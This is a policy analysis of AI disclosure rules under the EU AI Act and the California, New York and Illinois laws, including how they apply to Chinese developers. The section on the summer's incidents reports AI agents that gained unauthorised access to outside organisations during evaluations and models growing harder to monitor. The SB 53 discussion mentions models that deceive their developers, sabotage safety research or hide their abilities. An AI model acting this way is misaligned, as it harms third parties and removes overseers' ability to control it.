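What the measure requires depends heavily on how "necessary" is read. A company could argue that publication is unnecessary because the AI Office already has the full report and can assess the risk itself. Others could respond that outside experts often find mistakes that developers and officials miss, so publishing a summary nearly always helps with assessment. The second reading has some support in the Code's preamble, under which signatories must interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. But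 if publication were always necessary, the drafters would have had no reason to include the condition.

A company does not need to publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. This spares developers from repeating the same document for every small variant. However, readers would have trouble telling whether a missing summary means that the model qualified for this exception, the company thought publication unnecessary, or the company broke its promise.

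The public may see little of what the Code's signatories report. Mistral signed the Code, so if Mistral Large 3 has systemic risk, the company should have sent the AI Office a framework and a Model Report. Those documents may exist, but people who download the model cannot read them.

### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code in August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

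Neither Meta nor any of the nine Chinese developers in this comparison was on the list of signatories. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta had declined to sign and that the American administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to join. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, had said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

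Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does not reliably indicate how much a company discloses to the public. Meta has published a safety framework and test results although it did not sign the code, while Mistral, a signatory, has published neither.

The main benefit of signing the Code of Practice is a simpler relationship with the regulator. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code. But signing does not prove that a company complies with the Act, and the AI Office can still investigate it.

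### What a non-signatory must do

A company that refuses to sign the code of practice has the same legal duties as one that signs. Under Article 53, it can follow a European harmonised standard once one exists. Otherwise it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. According to the text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, Article 55 sets the same rule for models with systemic risk.

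In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that a company that has not signed the Code compare its own measures with the Code and explain any gaps. It also warns that the company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Meta could, for example, submit its existing framework and test results and argue that they achieve as much as the Code's procedures. xAI has to do something similar for transparency and copyright because it did not sign those chapters.

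Measure 10.2 applies only to signatories. The Act does not explicitly require companies that have not signed to publish even a summary of their risk assessments.

### Deadlines and fines

The rules have taken effect in stages. The year between the first two stages gave developers time to work with the AI Office before it could penalise them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

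| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties apply to models released from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce them |
| 2 August 2027 | Models that were on the market before August 2025 must comply |

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The fixed amount is higher only for companies with a turnover below 500 million euros. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it misleading information or refusing to let it evaluate a model.

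The Commission can go further than fines by restricting a model, withdrawing it from the market or ordering a recall, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A recall would achieve little for an open-weight model, so most of the AI Office's influence over these models comes before release.

### The first information requests

The AI Office began enforcement with only 36 staff in its evaluation unit, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the office can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

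The European Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent developers formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported them on 26 August.

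In one set of requests, on safety, the Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. The other set concerned copyright and training data. Virkkunen later said that about ten companies had received the safety questions and about twenty the copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Euractiv and Mondaq had reported more than 30 for copyright alone, so they may have mistaken the combined total for the copyright figure.

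Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. TVN24 does not name the Chinese companies or say which set of questions they received.

A request for information is a mild first step. If a company ignores it, the Commission can send a second one and then impose a fine. The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it can examine the most advanced models itself, etailment reports. Until it can, it depends largely on what developers tell it. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), criticises this dependence and calls for the EU to verify claims about compute and test results.

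### OpenAI, Anthropic and the summer's incidents

The first serious cases involved tests that went wrong. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during cyber evaluations. The evaluation company Irregular had mistakenly given the model real internet access, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

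Both companies reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires. But Virkkunen said the reports did not give the Commission an overall picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. No reporting duty can fully solve that problem, but publication can help a regulator because journalists and outside researchers may notice something a company has missed.

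ECO reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had since changed their practices. Uuk notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI had published evidence of this problem in its GPT-6 Astra system card two months earlier.

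The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission had not fined either company and confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that arise from a model's development, which would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before release. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

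If the exemption covers everything before release, any developer, not just these two companies, could use a dangerous model internally for months without having to tell the AI Office about it. If Article 55 applies during development, the AI Office could demand evidence about unreleased models, which system cards cover last.

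## What must be disclosed under American state laws?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and a summary of the risk assessment for each new model. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, though some of the Illinois duties start a year later. These laws guarantee the public more information than the EU AI Act does. But companies still set their own thresholds, and their reports on incidents and on models in internal use go to officials rather than the public.

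### Which developers SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. A company is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a framework and summarise their risk assessments.

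The compute total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. This is sensible because later training can add dangerous skills, as it did with GLM-5.3.

California's threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Heron, the imaginary model from the first section, is slightly above the EU's threshold and far below California's. Its developer would not have to give California any documents about Heron, despite the worrying result of its trial with volunteers. With 200 billion parameters, Heron would reach California's threshold only if the developer trained it on about 83 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion.

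### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
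- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The weapons clause covers help a model gives to a person, but the cyber clause covers only attacks the model carries out largely by itself. If a criminal used a model to write an exploit and then directed the attack himself, the attack could do a billion dollars of damage without meeting the definition. A developer could therefore leave that danger out of its assessment.

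The definition also excludes information already available elsewhere in a similar form. It doesn't count if Heron repeats a textbook, but it might if Heron works out why a particular experiment failed.

### What is public and what is confidential

| Document | Who must produce it | When | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Review at least once a year; publish material changes within 30 days | Yes |
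| Transparency report with basic facts | All frontier developers | By the model's release | Yes |
| Summary of the risk assessment and its results | Large developers | By the model's release, in the transparency report | Yes |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days; within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | No |

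The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights and manages the danger from models it uses internally. SB 53 does not prescribe any threshold or test. Its main effect is to make the company's own policy binding, because a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes.

Under SB 53, a company can change its framework, but it must publish a justification for any material change. The law sets no standard for how good the justification must be. Anthropic could therefore make a threshold harder to reach as long as it explained why. Zvi Mowshowitz accuses it of doing this with its threshold for new biological weapons.

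A transparency report includes basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, from which readers can learn almost nothing about its dangers. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can put all of this in a system card. Publishing this information late, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI did with Grok 4, would now break the law for any model above the compute threshold.

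Unlike the EU's code of practice, SB 53 requires these summaries whether or not publication is "necessary" to reduce risk. It also has no exemption for open-weight models. Releasing weights counts as deployment because it lets others copy and modify the model.

But a company only has to summarise the assessments it carried out under its own framework. If the framework doesn't include a biological test, the company may have no biological results to publish.

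Developers can remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. In the published version, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of removing it. They must also keep the full version for five years.

### Reports that only officials see

Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. These summaries partly fill a gap left by system cards, which usually appear only when a model is released. But California exempts the summaries from its public-records law, so a journalist cannot obtain them through a records request.

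The exemption also covers incident reports, and the definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. If a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, the developer must report it even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

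If an attack like the one on Hugging Face injured nobody and did less than a billion dollars of damage, the developer would have to report it to California only if the agents had also deceived the developer in this way. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor an annual incident report that does not name the companies.

A company cannot punish employees who work on these risks for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and update the employee every month on the investigation. These protections matter most for internal models, because outsiders have no documents to check a company's claims against.

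### Penalties

A large developer that breaks the law can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can sue to recover. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of revenue, and the EU's maximum fine is about 15 times higher. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic facts and report incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers.

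SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A public finding that it had misled people would probably harm a company such as OpenAI more than the fine would.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and, for the first time at any launch, in cybersecurity. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53.

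According to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law, watchdog claims* (2026), the Midas Project pointed to a passage in OpenAI's safety framework about models with High cyber risk. It calls for extra safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. If so, OpenAI violated SB 53 by failing to comply with its own framework.

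OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards are necessary only when a model combines High cyber capability with the ability to work independently over long periods. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card.

That concession helps the Midas Project's case more than OpenAI's. If a company can decide what its framework means when it writes a model's system card, the framework commits it to little in advance. SB 53 has a procedure for material changes to a framework, which includes publishing a justification, but a company can avoid it by calling the change a clarification. On the other hand, the ambiguous sentence may have meant what OpenAI says it meant, and a company that acted on a reasonable reading would have a good defence against a charge of making misleading statements.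 It is less clear that this would excuse failing to comply with the framework, because the good-faith exception covers only statements.

The Midas Project could make its accusation only because both documents were public. But it cannot sue under SB 53, which leaves that decision to the Attorney General.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The rewrite replaced much of the original text with language from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The compute threshold is the same, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York now also defines large developers by revenue.

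New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened, according to a memo by Hochul that Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces. California allows 15 days, counted from the discovery of the incident. A New York developer that spends two weeks deciding whether an event qualifies could therefore report it as late as a developer in California.

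New York also makes large developers register. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement and have paid a fee. To keep running its models there, a company must file before 1 January. It must renew the statement every two years and whenever ownership of the model changes.

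The statement that companies file in New York covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and nothing about a model's dangers. But PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* reports that the state will publish a list of companies that file it. The list is useful because developers rarely disclose how much compute they used, so outsiders would otherwise have to guess which companies the law covers.

A new office in New York's financial regulator will run the scheme and can make rules. MultiState reports that the rules could include further publication duties, so New York could require more detail without passing another law. Lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits.

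### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make developers hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) reports that companies must publish a redacted version of the audit report and send copies to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General. Companies must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

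Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* both give 1 January 2028 as the start of the audits. Hoodline gives 2027, but the law firms are more likely to be right about a legal deadline.

A compliance audit differs from a test of the model. If Heron were large enough for the law to apply, the auditor could check that the company ran its trial with volunteers, reported the result correctly and installed the filters its framework requires. The auditor would not necessarily repeat the trial or judge whether 60% against 35% is a "substantial" difference. Even so, the published report would be the first legally required evidence from outside the company that it had done what it promised.

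| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | 500 million dollars | 500 million dollars | 500 million dollars |
| Safety framework | Public | Public | Public |
| Report at a model's release | Public | Public | Public |
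| Summaries of risks from internal use | Confidential, every three months | Confidential, every three months | To the emergency agency, regularly |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, with a redacted public report |
| Registration | Not required | Every two years, with a fee | — |
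| Maximum penalty | 1 million dollars per violation | 1 million dollars, then 3 million for later violations | Separate amount for later violations |

The dash means it is unclear whether Illinois requires registration. The deadline for Illinois incident reports comes from Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The New York penalties come from a bill summary by BillTrack50, while Morrison Foerster gives a limit of $1 million per violation.

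The law firm ZwillGen (2025) reported in October that some other states were considering similar bills on frontier models. New York and Illinois have since enacted theirs. Another similar state law would add little for the public unless it required something new, such as a minimum set of tests.

### California's laws on auditors

An early version of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53*. The Legislature removed this requirement. In September 2026, California instead passed two laws about auditors.

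SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which must show expertise in assessing AI risks. A developer may pay such an organisation at market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the law does not require any developer to hire one. The organisations must report each year on their methods and funding, but these reports will not show the public what they found in a particular model.

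Under the original bill, if a certified model harmed someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, according to an early digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence in such a case. The change protects victims from a lenient auditor but leaves companies with less to gain from an audit.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, auditors must register before selling audits of compliance with California law, and they may not take a job with a company while they are auditing it. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor gives the report to the company under audit. There is no mention of a duty to publish it in the law's digest. The Illinois audits begin a year before the register opens.

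### The federal government

Federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Pozza and colleagues note that the administration wants a single federal law instead of a patchwork of state laws.

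Congress can override a state law, but an executive order alone cannot. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law or strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. California can let companies follow a federal standard for incident reports instead of the state's, as long as the federal standard is at least as strict, but there is no such alternative for the publication duties.

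Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three state laws already amount to a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. This weakens the complaint that state laws form a patchwork, at least for frontier models, since a company can meet most of the requirements with one framework and one system card. If Congress overrode the state laws without imposing similar duties, American developers would again decide for themselves whether to publish.

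The White House accord of September 2026 would not fill that gap. Trump and six technology companies agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and a company could adopt all three measures without publishing anything about its models.

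### Objections to the state laws

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected in 2025 that AI audits are expensive and the field is immature, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025). The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) quotes an estimate that an earlier version of the bill would have cost the state between $5 million and $10 million a year.

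The cost argument has some merit against audits but little against publication. The main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing frameworks and system cards before any law required them. A better objection is that the field is immature, so an inexperienced auditor could approve a bad framework and give the public false confidence. But auditors will not gain experience if nobody hires them, and Illinois has given the industry 18 months to prepare.

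A more serious objection is that companies write the standards they have to meet. A developer can break the law by missing a precise threshold in its framework, but a vague threshold is much harder to miss. The laws may therefore discourage the specific promises that would be most useful to the public. The laws do make vague promises visible and allow comparison with competitors' frameworks, but so far public comparison has not stopped companies from weakening their pledges. A short list of compulsory tests would deal with the problem better, though it might soon be out of date.

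The compute threshold is precise but measures the wrong thing. A smaller model can be dangerous, as Heron is, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute. The Legislature acknowledges in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. It defends the threshold as a way to spare smaller companies. A company can also estimate its compute before training, whereas it learns what a model can do only afterwards.

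California must review the definitions every year from 2027, but the review produces only recommendations. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covered, but amendments removed this power, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The European Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, but California's Legislature would have to pass a new law to cover one, and the model could be in use for months before it did.

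## Do the European and American rules reach Chinese developers?

The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. At least two of the largest Chinese models have probably passed its threshold for systemic risk. The threshold in the American state laws is ten times higher, and no Chinese model with published figures comes near it. Neither the EU nor any American state is known to have penalised a Chinese developer for failing to disclose risks.

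### Estimating training compute

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two when the model makes a prediction and four when the software works out how to correct it. Most large Chinese models use only part of their network on any given token. Kimi K3, for example, is divided into 896 "experts" and Moonshot AI lists 16 as active at a time, plus two that are always in use. The usual estimate therefore counts only the active parameters:

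training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 37 billion active parameters, so training it took roughly 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24, FLOP. That is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

The same calculation puts DeepSeek V4 Pro only 3% below the EU threshold, using the figures in the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

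| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Share of EU threshold | Tokens needed to reach EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% | 45 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30% | 52 trillion |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 68% | 42 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% | 34 trillion |
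| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | Unknown | — | — | 16 trillion |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95 billion | Unknown | — | — | 17.5 trillion |

The figure for GLM-5.3 is based on GLM-5. Z.ai's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), gives the number of active parameters, and Business Wire gives the number of tokens. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which belongs to the same line as GLM-5. Z.ai may have trained the base model further between GLM-5 and GLM-5.2, so the true figure for GLM-5.3 could be higher.

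Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are harder to classify, but both are probably over the EU threshold. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, genaiassembling's detailed summary of Moonshot's report, gives no token count, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists Alibaba's training data as undisclosed. If both models were trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, as GLM-5 was, K3 would have used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and Qwen3.8-Max 1.6 × 10^25. K3 would stay below the threshold only if Moonshot trained it on about as little text as its much smaller predecessor, for which *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion tokens.

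Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates the training compute of ByteDance's Doubao-pro at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, two and a half times the EU threshold. It warns that it may cover Chinese models less thoroughly than others, so its database may be missing some large ones.

None of these models approaches 10^26 FLOP. Moonshot would have needed to train K3 on about 160 trillion tokens to reach that level, ten times as many as it used for K2.

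### What the estimates leave out

The formula covers only pre-training, when a model learns from a huge body of text. Both the EU and California also count later training. After pre-training, DeepSeek trained separate expert models for several fields, such as mathematics and coding, and used them to teach one final model. If this later training added just over 3% to the total, as it easily could have, V4 Pro is above the EU threshold.

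Later training can also change how dangerous a model is without changing the estimate. The formula gives the same result for GLM-5.3 as for GLM-5.2, even though their hacking abilities differ greatly.

Developers report little about the computing they do outside the final training run. Epoch AI analysed research spending, using the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs use a minority of research compute. Abandoned experiments should not count towards a legal threshold, but an expert model that helped to train the final one probably should. Only the developer knows how much computing falls into each group.

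Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, complicates the question further. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek and Moonshot sent customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on its replies. China's internet regulator has investigated both companies over the possible leak of sensitive data, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*. Mowshowitz writes in *On Kimi K3* that distillation from Claude clearly explains some of K3's performance, but nowhere near all of it. Under the AI Act, computing used to generate training data counts towards a model's training total, but the much larger amount that Anthropic used to train Claude would not count towards K3's, even if K3 was trained on Claude's answers.

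### Near the frontier but below the threshold

DeepSeek estimates that V4 Pro is three to six months behind the best models on reasoning, and reports that it came close to Claude Opus 4.5 in internal tests of agents. Yet V4 Pro is estimated to have used about a fifteenth as much training compute as the older Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI puts Opus 4's training compute at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but labels that estimate "speculative".

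This mismatch gets worse every year because more efficient methods let increasingly capable models stay under a fixed threshold. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a base model that performs about as well as V4 Pro's with substantially fewer active parameters. Moonshot reports that K3's design and training are about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's.

Limited compute gives Chinese developers a particular reason to be efficient. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said, "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute," according to Fortune (2026). By restricting access to compute, American chip controls may help to keep Chinese models outside the scope of American disclosure laws.

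More models will cross the American threshold as compute budgets grow. The first in Epoch AI's dataset was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and the trend implies about 30 by the start of 2027. But DeepSeek's compute only tripled between V3 and V4 Pro, and tripling twice more would still leave it just short of 10^26.

### Designation by the Commission

The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

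That presumption works poorly for open-weight models because people who download a model don't have to register with its developer. The Commission would have to rely more on evidence of what the model can do. GLM-5.3 would be a reasonable candidate for designation, since Z.ai itself warned about its hacking ability. There is no public sign that the Commission has designated any Chinese model.

The state laws have no equivalent. New York's new office can make rules, but it is unclear whether those rules could cover a model below 10^26 FLOP.

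### Which Chinese companies pass the revenue test?

The revenue test in the state laws includes affiliates, so a conglomerate cannot avoid it by putting its AI team in a small subsidiary.

| Company | More than 500 million dollars, with affiliates? | Public accounts? |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu | Yes, many times over | Yes |
| ByteDance | Yes, by any plausible estimate | No |
| Z.ai, MiniMax | Not when they listed in Hong Kong | Yes |
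| DeepSeek, Moonshot, StepFun | Unknown | No |

Z.ai and MiniMax each reported less than 100 million dollars in annual revenue before they listed in January 2026. They have grown since, so their most recent full-year accounts would show whether either now qualifies.

DeepSeek is the most difficult case because its founder also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, and California counts companies under common control as affiliates. DeepSeek could therefore meet the revenue test through the fund's income, even if it earned very little from AI. The revenue of Moonshot's minority investors would count only if they controlled the company.

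The revenue test currently makes little difference to Chinese companies, because a developer must first pass the compute threshold. Alibaba has enough revenue to be covered but apparently has not trained a model with enough compute.

### How the EU reaches a foreign developer

A company counts as a provider under the EU AI Act whether it is established in the EU or in a third country, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*. The test is whether it places the model on the European market. The Act covers commercial supply even when the product is free, and its preamble lists direct downloads among the ways to supply a model. Moonshot would probably be covered on two grounds, because it sells access to K3 through its own service and publishes the weights.

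None of these duties apply to a model that stays in China. Chinese officials have talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models*. An expert panel proposed that China keep the most sensitive models unpublished or limit them to domestic use. If that happened, Europeans would lose access to those models and the AI Office would lose its right to request information about them.

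Article 54 requires a foreign developer to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a general-purpose model on the market. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative believes the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

Developers of open-weight models do not need a representative if the licence is free enough and the model has no systemic risk. GLM-5.3-Flash probably meets both conditions. It has 18 billion active parameters, according to Vultr, an American cloud company that offers it, so Z.ai would have had to train it on about 93 trillion tokens to pass the EU's compute threshold. Moonshot probably needs a representative for K3, because of both the model's training compute and its licence.

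A representative gives the AI Office someone to contact, but the fines fall on the developer. These fines are a more serious threat to a company with European customers than to one that only publishes weights. Open weights make it easier for the Commission to evaluate a model itself, since officials can download and test it even if the developer refuses to cooperate. But they would not see the developer's own results or learn why it released the model.

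### How an American state would enforce its law

A free download counts as deployment under California's SB 53, so a Chinese developer could not avoid the law by releasing its model for free. It is less clear whether California could enforce the law against the developer. New York's RAISE Act applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates in the state. A download by someone there might be enough for the act to apply, but no court has decided this.

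If Moonshot exceeded both the compute and revenue thresholds and released a model without a safety framework, California's Attorney General would first have to persuade a court that it had jurisdiction over the company. That usually requires evidence that the company deliberately did business in the state. Selling subscriptions to Californians would be good evidence, and stronger than uploading weights for anyone to download.

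The state would then have to deliver the legal papers, probably through the Chinese authorities if Moonshot had no American office, since China does not accept service by post. Even if California won, a Chinese court would be unlikely to collect a penalty for an American state. California would have to look for assets in the United States, such as a subsidiary's bank account or payments due from American customers. A penalty of at most a million dollars per violation might not be worth the effort.

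### Companies that host or modify the weights

American companies already rely heavily on Chinese models. Fortune reports that the programming company Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, that DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 for some of its simpler work, and that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model.

In the EU, a platform that stores another company's weights does not become the provider, and neither does a cloud company that runs the unmodified model under its original name. A company that offers the model under its own name may become the provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its model's distribution, anyone who then builds the model into a product for the European market takes on the provider's duties.

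Companies that retrain a model are usually exempt from these duties too. Under the guidelines, a company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For GLM-5, that would be about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than most fine-tuning takes. A malicious user could remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that compute, so the rule does little about the most worrying modifications.

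The Act separately covers some uses of AI systems outside the EU. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For EU Businesses Using China-Based AI Services* discusses European companies whose Chinese subsidiaries use tools such as DeepSeek or Kimi. A subsidiary that sends the output to Europe for use there may fall within the Act, but that would not require the model's developer to publish a risk assessment.

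SB 53 does not require a company to publish anything merely for hosting someone else's model. A company that modifies the model could be covered, because the law counts the compute used in the original training together with whatever the company adds. If K3 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and an American company added 9 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the new model would exceed the threshold. The American company would then have to publish documents about it, but SB 53 would require nothing from Moonshot for the original.

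### What regulators have done so far

The clearest step against Chinese companies is the AI Office's first round of information requests, which several of them received. On 1 September 2026, the Commission would not even say where the recipients were based, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). By 9 October, Virkkunen had confirmed that Chinese companies were among the recipients but had not named them, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

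The safety questions went to the companies with the most advanced models, and the Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluators should test them, according to TVN24. The copyright questions went to companies that had neither published a detailed training-data summary nor joined informal talks with the AI Office, Mondaq reports. A Chinese company that received the copyright questions had therefore apparently not published this summary, the one document the Act requires from every developer.

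A request is not a finding that a company broke the law. Mätzler notes that the AI Office titled the first requests "Simple request for information". The Commission has not published any replies, so it is unclear whether the Chinese companies answered.

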